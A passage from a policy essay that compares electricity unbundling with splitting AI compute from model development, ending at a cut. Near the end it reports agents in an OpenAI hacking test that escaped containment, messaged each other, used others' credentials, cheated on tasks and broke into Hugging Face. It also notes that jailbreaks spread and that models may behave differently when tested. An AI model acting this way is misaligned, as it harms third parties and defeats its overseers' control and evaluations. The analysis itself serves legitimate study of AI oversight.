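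Other plants have to raise their output in those few seconds. Sensors detect the falling frequency and automatically open valves that let more steam or water into the turbines. A plant can help only if it was running below full output. Wind farms, solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through electronics and do not automatically supply inertia, but they can respond much faster than a valve. Texas also lets some noncritical customer equipment respond to changes in frequency. If this is not enough, the switches disconnect one group of customers after another until demand matches supply or the whole grid shuts down.

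Power lines can overload each other in a similar way. Suppose three identical parallel lines can each safely carry 400 MW, and they are carrying 1,000 MW of their combined 1,200 MW capacity. If one failed, its share would immediately move to the other two. Each would then carry 500 MW, and protective equipment might disconnect them too. Overloads of this kind helped spread the 2003 blackout in North America. Operators therefore plan for the grid to survive the loss of any single large component. In this example, they would limit the total flow to 800 MW, the most that two lines can safely carry. If a line did fail, they would lower the limit again to prepare for the next failure.

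### Why separate companies need a common operator

Now suppose three companies own the three lines. Each would like to sell all 400 MW of its capacity, and each could truthfully say its own line was within its limit, because the danger comes only from the combined load. Plant owners face a similar temptation. A plant usually earns the most from selling energy when it runs at full output, but then it has no spare capacity for an emergency. All plants share the same frequency, so an owner who keeps some capacity free protects competitors who do not.

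Someone therefore has to monitor the whole system, limit the flows and order or pay some plants to hold capacity back. The companies have three seconds after a failure, which is too short to negotiate, so they need to agree on the rules beforehand and give one body the authority to enforce them, even by cutting off paying customers, as the Texas operator did in the winter storm of 2021. Managers in an integrated company could give such orders to their own staff, but after unbundling the operator had to be able to give them to other companies.

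A large grid can have several operators, each responsible for one area, as long as they fit into a hierarchy. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent. One standard requires the body that balances an area to restore the balance within a fixed time after a sudden large loss. Wide-area coordinators oversee these bodies, and NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* compares their relationship to that of air traffic controllers and pilots.

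A power grid can fail even when it has an operator. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in what ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes as the continent's most severe blackout in over 20 years. The problem began with voltage, not a shortage of power. The expert panel's final report, published in March (ENTSO-E, 2026), traces the blackout to rapid rises in voltage and a cascade of generators disconnecting. Equipment at a power plant disconnects it when voltage gets dangerously high, and the plant can then no longer help hold the voltage down. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists oscillations, gaps in voltage control and differences in how voltage was regulated among the many interacting causes.

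The cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, and full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The automatic switches cut off customers, but Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that they couldn't stop a blackout caused by overvoltage. Cutting off customers reduces demand, which tends to push voltage up, so switches designed for a different kind of failure were of little use.

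Spain's power companies and its system operator, Red Eléctrica, have argued about responsibility since the blackout. The president of the large companies' association said that Red Eléctrica had ignored repeated warnings about voltage and had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (plants that spin in step with the grid), according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). The companies have an interest in blaming the operator, but Spain's competition regulator has also criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination. It wants Red Eléctrica to take more control of the power stations that restart the grid after a blackout, and it warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restart (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The operator's exact powers therefore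 matter a great deal in a separated industry, as does whether it has practised using them.

### What links compute to models

If a data centre loses half its chips, some work stops, but the rest continues and chips in other data centres do not slow down. A model is connected to its compute by a contract, the software that runs on the machines, the engineering work that fits the model to particular chips, and the amount of capacity available.

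Training can usually tolerate interruptions, because developers save copies of the partly trained model at intervals and can restart from the last one. In a single large run, thousands of chips exchange results at every step, so one faulty chip can hold up the others, somewhat as a fault spreads through a grid. But the delay does not spread to another developer's model.

But waiting is expensive for a developer that must pay rent on idle machines. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic rents Colossus 1, a large SpaceX data centre, for $1.25 billion a month. At that price, a week's pause could waste almost $300 million.

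Moving to another data centre costs money too. The developer needs a contract there, has to transfer its data, and may have to rewrite software for different chips. Constantin reports that SpaceX had trouble combining Colossus 1 with its other data centres because of communication delays and mismatched chips. Anthropic still rented the site, so compute can pass from one developer to a direct rival, although the buyer has to do some engineering first.

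A model that people are using is harder to interrupt. A provider can answer their requests more slowly, turn some away, or send them to another data centre if it has spare machines. When drone strikes damaged Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, customers had to move their work to other Amazon sites, as Haranas (2026) recounts in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*. Those sites evidently had some spare capacity. If one of the three largest cloud companies failed everywhere, its competitors might not have enough to take on its work, and no equivalent of a grid operator requires them to keep a reserve.

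### Cascades inside the cloud

Failures can also cascade through cloud services, because these services depend closely on each other. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a cascade that began in Northern Virginia late on 19 October 2025 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. DynamoDB is a database on which many other Amazon services rely. Programs look up its network address in a directory that Amazon's software updates automatically. That night, one copy of the updating software ran unusually slowly and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left the directory with no address for the database. Engineers had to repair the directory by hand.

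Amazon's engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but by then the fault had spread. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers uses the database to keep track of them, and it had lost track of many. When the database came back, the system had so many servers to check that each check expired before it could finish, and the work piled up. Amazon had no established procedure for this. The engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of the system.

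New servers then started without working network connections, because another system had a backlog. Automatic health checks removed working machines from service as faulty, in some cases leaving too few to carry the load. Protective equipment on a grid can similarly disconnect a sound power plant. Engineers turned off part of the automation to get the machines back, and Amazon later said it would limit how much capacity the checks can remove.

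Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, so a training run in progress could have continued if it needed none of the broken services. Customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies. But for part of the night, some users of Amazon's data-analysis service could not run queries in any region, because a defect made the service check their identities in Virginia.

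Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 was even more like a grid cascade. A hidden Windows defect made servers freeze under heavy load. According to Microsoft (2026), planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from its Teams software had moved to the affected servers, and North American use was at its peak. The company says this combination was normal and would have caused no disruption without the defect. As servers froze, the system automatically redistributed their traffic. More than 80% of the servers in a key gateway eventually stopped responding, according to Spiker's *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (2026). The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, based on the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Haranas lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected, though not because their models stopped working.

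Outages can also spread from a compute provider to other companies' AI models. On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had trouble at about the same time. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, said its compute centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic, which rents Colossus 1 in the same city, blamed an infrastructure problem, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. No one publicly confirmed a common cause, and OpenAI's explanation suggests that at least part of the overlap was chance.

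So AI services do fail together, partly because they share a compute provider. Selling off the models would not remove that shared point of failure, either in Memphis or at AWS.

### How AI safety failures spread

An AI model can be available all year and do serious harm throughout. If it is helping someone plan an attack, the right response may be to shut it down, which counts as a failure of availability. A grid operator rarely faces this conflict between preventing harm and staying available, because it cuts off customers only as a last resort to keep the power on for everyone else.

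Anyone who steals a trained model's files, or downloads them after the developer publishes them, can copy them and run the model on other machines. Those copies still work if the developer switches off its own service. Methods of misuse are even easier to copy. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is only text, so people can share it within minutes, and it sometimes works on other companies' models.

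Failures can also spread through shared components. Developers use much of the same open-source software and train on overlapping data, and many smaller companies adapt a model that someone else built. A hidden flaw in the original model can pass into every product based on it, even if those products run in different data centres and belong to competing companies.

Wide use of a single model spreads harm without any copying between companies. Millions of people may be using it, and if it gives dangerous advice in a certain situation, it can do so wherever that situation arises. Such a flaw can stay hidden for months. Microsoft's faulty update had been running worldwide for more than three months, Spiker reports, and testing had missed the defect because the company's labs used a different mix of traffic and equipment. Safety tests can likewise miss a model's dangerous behaviour if they do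 not resemble the way people use it.

Spare capacity is a poor defence against this kind of failure. A grid that can survive the loss of its largest plant can cope with a broken turbine because the other plants' turbines are probably sound. But a second data centre running the same model has the same flaw. A different model might not, which is a reason to have more independent developers, as long as they do not all build on the same components.

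### What a coordinator for AI would do

Many AI developers depend on a few clouds, a single flaw can reach millions of users, and one company's release puts pressure on its rivals to hurry. Someone who finds the comparison with electricity convincing could cite these facts to argue that AI is tightly coupled too. They are also a good reason not to treat each developer's safety as a private matter.

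But these links do not create a need for something like a grid operator. A generator slows down when another plant fails, whatever its owner wants. A developer that sees a rival release a model can choose how to respond, even if one of the options is expensive, and has days or months to decide. Some AI failures do spread quickly, and a cyberattack carried out by software could spread within minutes. Even then, telling a data centre to do more or less computing would not restore any balance. The useful orders would be to stop particular uses, block an account or repair a flaw.

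A coordinator for outages would have the more familiar job. It could require cloud companies to hold some capacity in reserve, decide which users get it first, and make companies practise moving their work and restarting their systems. These drills may be the most valuable measure, since neither Amazon nor Spain had properly prepared for the recovery it needed.

For safety failures, a coordinator would collect reports of flaws and attacks, warn every developer that uses the affected component, and order companies to fix or withdraw a dangerous model. It would have no single measurement, like grid frequency, to show that something had gone wrong or that an order had worked. It also could not recall copies on machines it did not know about, so its authority would be most useful before a model's files left the developer's control.

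This weakens one argument for keeping AI companies integrated. Compute and models do not have to be balanced from second to second, so AI companies do not need common ownership for that purpose. Electricity does need such balancing, but even there an operator could take over the job from the integrated company. This does little to support a split, though, because copying, shared components and wide use of one model would all continue after it. The evidence best fits the third view, that duties matter more than ownership, because a company can report flaws, rehearse a recovery or obey a withdrawal order whether or not it owns data centres. Ownership would mainly affect how many companies have to act. An order to withdraw Gemini could go largely to Google, while an order to withdraw Claude might have to reach Anthropic and every cloud company that runs it.

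## Uniform electricity and differing AI models

A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy that a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour, and it warms a room equally well whichever power plant produced it. Every plant on a grid feeds the same wires at the same frequency, so nobody can trace power from a particular plant to a particular heater. When a retailer buys from a plant, the plant puts an agreed amount of energy into the grid, the retailer's customers take the same amount out, and meters record both amounts.

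A basic contract between a generator and a retailer only has to specify the amount of electricity, the place, the time and the price. It might cover 100 megawatts at a named point on the grid between 5 and 6 p.m. on Tuesday, for $40 per megawatt-hour (1,000 kWh). The place matters because power lines can reach capacity, and the time matters because electricity is hard to store in bulk. The retailer doesn't have to know how the plant works. If the plant breaks down, the system operator calls on another one and bills the seller for the difference, and customers usually notice nothing.

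Plants do differ in other ways, such as how much inertia they provide and how fast they can change their output, and grid operators can pay for those qualities separately. A dirty or badly run plant can also harm people who live nearby, whether or not they buy its power. But customers get the same electricity whichever plant wins the sale, and it is equally safe to use.

Rival generators therefore compete chiefly on cost. Suppose three plants of 100 megawatts each offer power at $20, $35 and $60 per megawatt-hour, and demand is 150 megawatts. A typical wholesale market takes all the power from the first plant and half from the second, and pays both $35 per megawatt-hour. The third plant earns nothing until demand exceeds 200 megawatts or its owner can offer a price below $35, because the owner can't attract buyers with better electricity.

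Integrated companies sold the same uniform product for most of a century, so uniformity alone did not cause separation. Knowledge Problem's *Vertical Integration and Wholesale Power Markets* attributes separation to two later changes. Efficient gas turbines reduced the advantage of very large plants in the 1980s, and computerised trading made it cheaper for separate companies to deal with each other.

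### What electricity companies lost and gained by splitting

Even with such a simple product, one company can be cheaper to run than two. Economists usually measure the difference like this:

S = (C1 + C2 − C12) / C12

C1 is what one company would spend just to generate power, C2 is what another would spend just to run the wires, and C12 is what a single company would spend to do both. If the two separate companies would spend $114 million in total and the single company would spend $100 million, S is 14%. The saving can come from planning plants and lines together, sharing staff and information, or not having to write contracts.

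Gugler, Liebensteiner and Schmitt (2017), in *Vertical disintegration in the European electricity sector*, estimated the saving from integration at 14% for a utility of median size and 21% for one of mean size, which was more than twice the median size. They also reviewed earlier estimates, which range from 3% in Italy to more than 40% in Switzerland. The best-known high estimate comes from Kwoka (2002), in *Vertical economies in electric power*. Meyer (2011), in *Benchmarking Economies of Vertical Integration in U.S. Electricity Supply*, found an average of 19% for one kind of split. Meyer's (2012) literature review, *Vertical Economies and the Costs of Separating Electricity Supply*, found that the cost depended heavily on which stages a government separated.

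| Source | What it covers | Stages | Saving from integration, or cost of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwoka | 147 US utilities, 1989 | Generation and distribution | 27% at the median, 42% at the mean |
| Meyer, 2011 | US utilities | Generation from networks and retail | 19% on average |
| Gugler and colleagues | 28 utilities in 16 European countries, 2000–2010 | Generation and transmission | 14% at the median, 21% at the mean |
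| Meyer, 2012 | Review of earlier studies | Networks from generation and retail | 2–8% |
| Meyer, 2012 | Review of earlier studies | Generation from retail as well | 20% or more |

The gap between the last two rows is related to risk. Companies lose some coordination when a government separates only the network, but if it also separates generation from retail, each side is exposed to swings in the wholesale price. A high price helps the generator and hurts the retailer, so a company that owns both is partly protected. California's two largest utilities didn't have enough of that protection in the 2000–01 crisis.

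The Australian Energy Council (2020), an industry body, summarises a study that found a similar benefit. A retailer combined with a 540-megawatt generator had costs 15–17% lower than the two businesses operating separately. The generator covered about 64% of the retailer's peak demand but only 23% of the energy its customers used, so owning generation for only part of its demand still gave the retailer a good deal of protection.

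The largest estimates probably overstate what a split costs today. Kwoka's data come from 1989, before wholesale markets had developed, when a separate company had fewer ways to buy power or manage risk. Gugler and colleagues also cite a study by Triebs and colleagues that allowed for specialised companies using different technology from integrated ones. It estimated that integration saved US utilities only 4.4% between 2000 and 2003.

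There were also gains. Cicala (2022), in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, used hourly records from 1999 to 2012 to compare areas before and after they let a market decide which plants would run. Markets reduced production costs by 5%. Areas traded 25% more electricity with each other, which raised the gains from that trade by 55%, and the cost of running uneconomical plants fell by 16%. NBER's *Imperfect Electricity Markets versus Imperfect Regulation* reports that an earlier version of the work put the saving at $3 billion a year.

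Subtracting Cicala's 5% from the 14% in Gugler and colleagues' study would be wrong, because the first figure covers generation alone, while the second covers generation and transmission together. Cicala also measured the effect of markets, which utilities could join without selling their plants, so the 5% can't all be attributed to a split.

Customers did not necessarily receive the savings. *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices* (MacKay and Mercadal, 2022) found that American generators raised their markups by more than their costs fell, so consumer prices went up. *Unbundling, Regulation and Pricing* (Heim, Krieger and Liebensteiner, 2018) found that grid charges in Germany fell by roughly 5–9% after a milder reform, which required local networks to become legally separate companies but let them keep the same owner. On cost, the case for unbundling was therefore close, even though electricity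 is about as easy to trade as any product.

These percentages don't apply directly to AI, but two of the findings behind them are relevant. Gugler and colleagues found that integration was worth more to innovative companies, which they identified by their patents, and AI companies innovate constantly. Meyer's point about risk may matter even more. Model developers buy enormous amounts of compute, so a rise in its price hurts them and helps compute providers, much as a rise in the wholesale price of power hurts retailers and helps generators.

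### How far compute is a commodity

Compute is like electricity in one important way, since unused capacity can't be stored. Owners of oil or gold can wait for a better price, but a provider loses every hour that a chip sits unused, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, a report on plans to trade compute.

However, an hour on one chip isn't worth the same as an hour on another. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs). *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) reports that Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times faster than the H100, which Nvidia had introduced two years earlier. It estimates that producing text on three-year-old H100s costs about five times as much per token (a word or part of a word).

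Even identical chips can be worth different amounts. Ten thousand H100s in one building, connected by very fast links, can train a large model together. The same number spread across a hundred small data centres would supply as many GPU-hours but be far less useful for training, though they might still work well for answering separate user requests. A developer also has to consider security, how long it can keep the machines, and whether its software runs on them.

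Buyers can put all this in a contract, but the contract is longer than one for power. The market also lacks a well-established price. Carmen Li, chief executive of Silicon Data, which tracks GPU rents, says that two companies buying similar amounts of computing power could pay very different prices without knowing whose was more reasonable (金融界, *芝商所(CME.US)计划于10月5日推出算力期货 开辟对冲AI风险新途径*, 2026). She has an interest in saying so, since her company sells a daily index that combines prices from cloud companies, other data centres and private rentals into a standard hourly rate.

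CME Group, a large American exchange operator, planned to list two futures contracts on that index from 5 October 2026. Dina (2026) described them in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* as giving AI compute its first public reference price. One contract would track rents for the H100 chip, and the other would track rents for the newer B200. Each would represent 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, and would settle in cash, with no computing delivered.

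Suppose a developer expects to rent 10,000 H100s next month and buys 10,000 contracts. If the index rises by 50 cents an hour, the developer's rent might go up by $3.65 million, and the contracts would pay it the same amount. The contracts could therefore replace some of the protection that an integrated company gets from owning data centres. They would not cover the full increase if the developer's own rent rose faster than the index, which is quite likely for a large cluster with special networking.

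The market for compute futures was still at an early stage in late 2026. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, asked for public comment in August, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). Bautzer's *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (2026) reported that CME's chief executive objected to the long review when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product. Campbell's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* found that the planned October launch was then delayed because CME would not have approval in time.

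The CFTC had more than 100 responses by 29 October (Srinivasan (2026), *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Three weeks later, other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were seeking approval for their own contracts, and a start-up called Compute Desk had raised $45 million for price indexes, trading tools and technology to deliver actual computing (Srinivasan (2026), *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

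It isn't yet clear which price for GPU compute the market will trust. Exchanges have paired up with competing index providers, as Wong and Graham (2026) describe in *The GPU compute index race begins*. In *GPU compute derivatives are put to the test*, Wong and Graham (2026) raise two cautionary precedents. Banks manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate, and Congress banned onion futures in 1958 after traders cornered the market.

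Even with a trusted price, a developer would still be committed to the machines it had reserved. Jasper Zhang, chief executive of the computing company Hyperbolic, argues that a company can protect itself against rising rents and still be stuck paying for chips it no longer needs. EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026) reports that he proposes a market for reselling them. Such a market would help a developer that wanted to postpone a training run after a worrying safety test.

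Compute is therefore closer to crude oil, which comes in grades, than to electricity. A buyer who needs a few H100s for a month can already compare offers, but a developer planning a large training run has to negotiate much more specific terms. A split would make the developer more dependent on those negotiations. That would make a split more expensive than one would expect from the comparison with electricity, but not impossible.

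### Why models are not a commodity

On 20 October the Hyperliquid Policy Center asked the CFTC to permit contracts on the price of tokens, the units of AI model output, as well as on GPU rents, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). Token contracts would treat a million tokens somewhat like a megawatt-hour. But one model may need only a thousand tokens to solve a problem that another can't solve with a million. A useful price index would have to name the model or at least specify its capability.

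These differences affect the final customer. Kshirsagar describes building a product on an AI model as "renting cognition." The product's reasoning and writing are only as good as the model's, whereas a factory can change electricity suppliers without making its products better or worse.

Models also differ in safety, which buyers find much harder to judge than ability. A law firm can give two models the same hundred contracts to review and see which does better, but it can't easily find out whether either would help a stranger plan a cyberattack, or behave badly in a situation that comes up once in a million conversations. The firm may also have little reason to check, because the victim would probably be someone else. Developers publish safety tests, but these are harder to interpret than a record of power cuts.

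An electricity generator that wins business by cutting its costs still sells the same kilowatt-hour. An AI developer can compete on price, but it can also win business by making its model more capable, and a more capable model may be more dangerous in the wrong hands. Some of that capability could make the model safer, for example by helping it recognise an attack, but customers pay for capability whether or not the developer has made the model safe.

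In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) warned early on that competition might push companies to release products faster and invest less in safety research, while a more concentrated industry might take more account of accidents and misuse. They also saw dangers in concentration, since a flaw in one widely used model could affect much of the economy. They proposed keeping the market open to new competitors and having regulators set safety standards for the most capable models.

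The electricity record helps little in choosing between those dangers because it shows what happened to the cost and supply of a product that stayed the same. If a split brought more developers into AI, the products would change, and a regulator could not tell from lower prices whether the public was better off.

### When integration in AI helps

The economic theory of integration in AI is still new. The most relevant work, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026), studies companies that develop models and companies that adapt those models for their own users, called deployers. It does not examine a split between compute providers and developers.

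Their mathematical model has two periods. In the first, an established developer sets a licence fee and decides how open to make its AI model, meaning how much information and how many tools it offers to help others adapt it. A deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model. In the second period, a rival developer arrives, and the deployer can switch. By then the deployer has learned how the first model behaves, so adapting it further takes less effort. But some of what the first developer disclosed also makes the rival's model easier to adopt.

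When the developer and deployer are separate companies, the fee discourages the deployer from adapting the model as much as would be best for both. The developer may also hold back information to make switching harder. If the two merge, the fee disappears and the merged company has an incentive to share information internally. But in the version that Xu and colleagues analyse most fully, it also commits itself to its own model and gives up the chance to use a rival model that would be cheaper to adapt.

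The effect of integration depends on how much the deployer learns that is useful only with the first model. If it learns a lot, integration raises profits, consumer welfare and total welfare. If it learns little, integration can reduce all three, because the company gives up a cheaper alternative for little in return. These effects change if the merged company can still use a rival's model.

The same reasoning might apply to compute and models, with a cloud company's markup in place of the licence fee and the engineering that fits a model to particular chips in place of the deployer's learning. Common ownership would then be most valuable where that engineering is hard to reuse elsewhere, as it may be for Google, which designs both its chips and its models. It would be less valuable to a developer that can switch providers. At least some developers seem able to switch, since Anthropic uses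 a data centre owned by SpaceX, a direct rival.

Whether that analogy holds needs further research. Xu and colleagues also keep the quality of the underlying models fixed, so their results can't show whether integration would speed up progress or make AI safer. Welfare as they define it could rise even as a dangerous model spread more widely.

A merged company can also do harm that their merged company does not. Vipra and Korinek worry that a dominant developer could extend its power into the markets that use its models, where competition would otherwise keep prices down. They want regulators to watch integration with suppliers for similar reasons. An integrated company can be more efficient and still treat its rivals unfairly.

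### Whether models are becoming interchangeable

One reply is that models may become a commodity after all. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* argued in October 2025 that they were well on the way, with capabilities levelling off and open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, approaching the quality of proprietary ones. It predicted that companies would compete mainly over the applications built on the models.

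Half of this argument no longer holds up well, because AI capabilities did not level off in 2026. The paper acknowledged that companies with the most training capacity could gain a lasting advantage if more computing kept producing better models. The paper described this as increasingly implausible, but it now looks like a serious possibility.

The part about open-weight models has held up better. Xu and colleagues cite a July 2026 evaluation by the testing company Artificial Analysis that ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third on its index of ability, comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Moonshot released the full model for download. Developers had also published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by August. But Meta, long the leading American supplier of open weights, did not offer Muse Spark for download when it introduced the model in April.

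Similar scores don't make models easy to exchange. A business that has spent months writing instructions for one model, testing its answers and collecting data to improve them will have to redo some of that work for another. A company can also build its product around several developers' models from the start, as the coding tool Cursor did. In July a coalition of developers, cloud companies and open-source groups argued that open weights help customers avoid lock-in. The cloud companies in the coalition also have a commercial reason to want cheap models, because customers would then have more to spend on computing.

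Many models are probably becoming interchangeable for routine work, while the most capable ones remain distinct. Vipra and Korinek predicted something similar in 2023, expecting a tendency towards monopoly at the frontier and intense competition behind it. A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries may soon choose a model mostly on price, much as it buys electricity.

But it would be buying on price without being able to see how safe each model is. Two models with the same score can have very different safeguards, and the cheaper one may be cheaper partly because its developer spent less on them. Price competition in electricity is relatively harmless to the customer because a kilowatt-hour has no hidden quality for a seller to cut. If models became interchangeable in ability before buyers could compare their safety, careful developers would find it harder to charge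 for the extra safety, and the case for a minimum safety standard would get stronger.

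## Counting power outages and counting AI safety failures

A minimum safety standard for AI would be hard to evaluate, because AI has no equivalent of the minutes without power that electricity regulators compare from year to year. People haven't agreed on which AI failures to count, and the worst are so rare that regulators would learn little from counting them for decades.

### Minutes without power

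Utilities describe outages with three averages. The System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) is the time the average customer spends without power in a year. The System Average Interruption Frequency Index (SAIFI) is the number of interruptions the average customer has in a year. The Customer Average Interruption Duration Index (CAIDI) is the average length of an interruption.

SAIDI = sum of (r × n) / N

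SAIFI = sum of n / N

CAIDI = SAIDI / SAIFI

Here n is the number of customers who lose power in one outage, r is how long that outage lasts, and N is the number of customers the utility serves. The sums cover all the outages in the year.

Suppose a utility with 100,000 customers has two outages. In one, 20,000 customers lose power for 90 minutes, and in the other, 5,000 lose it for 240 minutes. Customers spend a total of 3 million minutes without power, so SAIDI is 30 minutes. SAIFI is 25,000 / 100,000, or 0.25 interruptions, and CAIDI is 120 minutes. CAIDI can get worse when service gets better. Preventing the 90-minute outage would reduce SAIDI to 12 minutes but double CAIDI to 240.

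American customers went without power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, nearly twice the annual average of the previous decade, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025). They had an average of 1.5 interruptions each, so the average length of an interruption (CAIDI) was a little over seven hours. Customers in South Carolina, which Hurricane Helene hit, averaged nearly 53 hours without power, while those in Arizona and Massachusetts averaged less than two.

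These figures leave out momentary interruptions and count a hospital the same as a holiday home. But customers notice outages themselves, and a utility knows how many customers it has.

### Storms and shortages

Hurricanes and other major events caused 80% of the hours without power in 2024. Excluding such events, American customers lose power for about two hours in a typical year. Regulators often look at this smaller number because one hurricane can hide years of improvement or neglect in a utility's everyday work.

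To separate the two, utilities use a rule from the engineering standard IEEE 1366. They calculate SAIDI for each day of the previous five years and take the logarithm of each result. If a is the average of those logarithms and b is their standard deviation, a "major event day" is any day when SAIDI exceeds:

threshold = exp(a + 2.5b)

If the logarithms follow a bell curve, about 2.3 days a year cross the threshold. The method does reveal bad everyday service. Customers in Puerto Rico lost power for 36 hours in 2025 outside major events, and for another 23 hours because of them, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* (2026). But each utility's threshold depends on its own past, so a day that counts as exceptional in Arizona might be ordinary in Puerto Rico. Also, stronger poles and flood walls help most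 on the days that the calculation excludes.

Shortages of generating capacity are even harder to measure because they are so rare. Planners in much of North America try to have enough power plants that demand exceeds supply on no more than one day in ten years, on average. They check this with a model instead of waiting for shortages. For example, a small grid with ten 100-megawatt plants, each out of service 5% of the time, can't meet a demand of 800 megawatts if three or more plants are out at once. If the plants break down independently, the chance of that is about 1.2%, so about nine days a year with that much demand would use up the allowance of 0.1 shortage days a year.

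Planners can take the 5% from maintenance records, because individual plants break down often. Checking that plants break down independently is much harder. In the Texas winter storm of 2021, cold disabled many plants and much of their gas supply at the same time.

A region's record of shortages is also a poor check on the model. A region that exactly met the standard would have a 37% chance of going ten years without a shortage, and a region with twice the risk would still have a 14% chance. The standard counts a day when a few thousand customers lose power for an hour the same as a day when millions do. AI disasters are also too rare to be a good check on risk estimates, and AI developers, unlike grid planners, do not have decades of records on the parts of the system that might fail.

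### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models worked as AI agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step human instructions. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online and, from 11 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

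Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring software flagged it. Its staff removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a security alert about the company's own network prompted an investigation on 19 July. Staff linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company disclosed its role the next day. In that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that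 Hugging Face had already stopped the attack when the two companies' teams connected.

OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, neither of which they should have been able to do. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how significant this was, and testing resumed after repairs.

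The number of known cases also grew as OpenAI looked for more. In late July it described a small number of cases in which its models had used other people's exposed passwords or keys. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties, and its review was continuing, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Hugging Face remained the most severe case. A count of incidents made in July would have been far too low.

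### What is missing from a count

OpenAI at first understood the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* later described it as a case of misalignment, in which models used strategies that nobody had intended. The company also calls agents' unwanted posts on other people's websites "agent spam". A register of security breaches would leave out most agent spam, and a register of deaths and injuries would also leave out the attack.

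*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom convened, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) notes that the experts expected it would be hard to define an "adverse event" and to give the government enough staff to monitor reports of such events.

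A failure rate also needs a measure of exposure, like the number of customers in SAIDI. Suppose one developer has ten incidents in a billion conversations and another has five in a hundred million. The second has fewer incidents but five times the rate. However, conversations are an uneven measure, since one may be a request for a recipe and another may set an agent working for days. Incidents are also hard to count. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, as 700 (one for each agent that took part), or as more than 17,000 (one for each recorded action). And when people run downloaded models on their own machines, nobody can count the use.

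Someone other than the developer also has to be able to see failures. Hugging Face could because it was the victim and had good monitoring. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later studied about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI chose to give them this access, which was unusually good. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it responded. Mission Local says they studied the period from 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini says 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes the warnings in May.

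Tests could make up for some of this if their results predicted how a model behaves in use. The July test was designed to measure how well models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It contained 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Many agents found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, then attacked Hugging Face to learn how to make the answers look legitimate. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scoring did not check whether answers looked legitimate. The scores would not have revealed the most important discovery about these models, which was that they would break into another company to pass a test.

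Researchers would normally check whether a test predicts real failures by comparing its results with a record of those failures, but AI has no such record. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when engineers inspect a power line.

### What developers have to report

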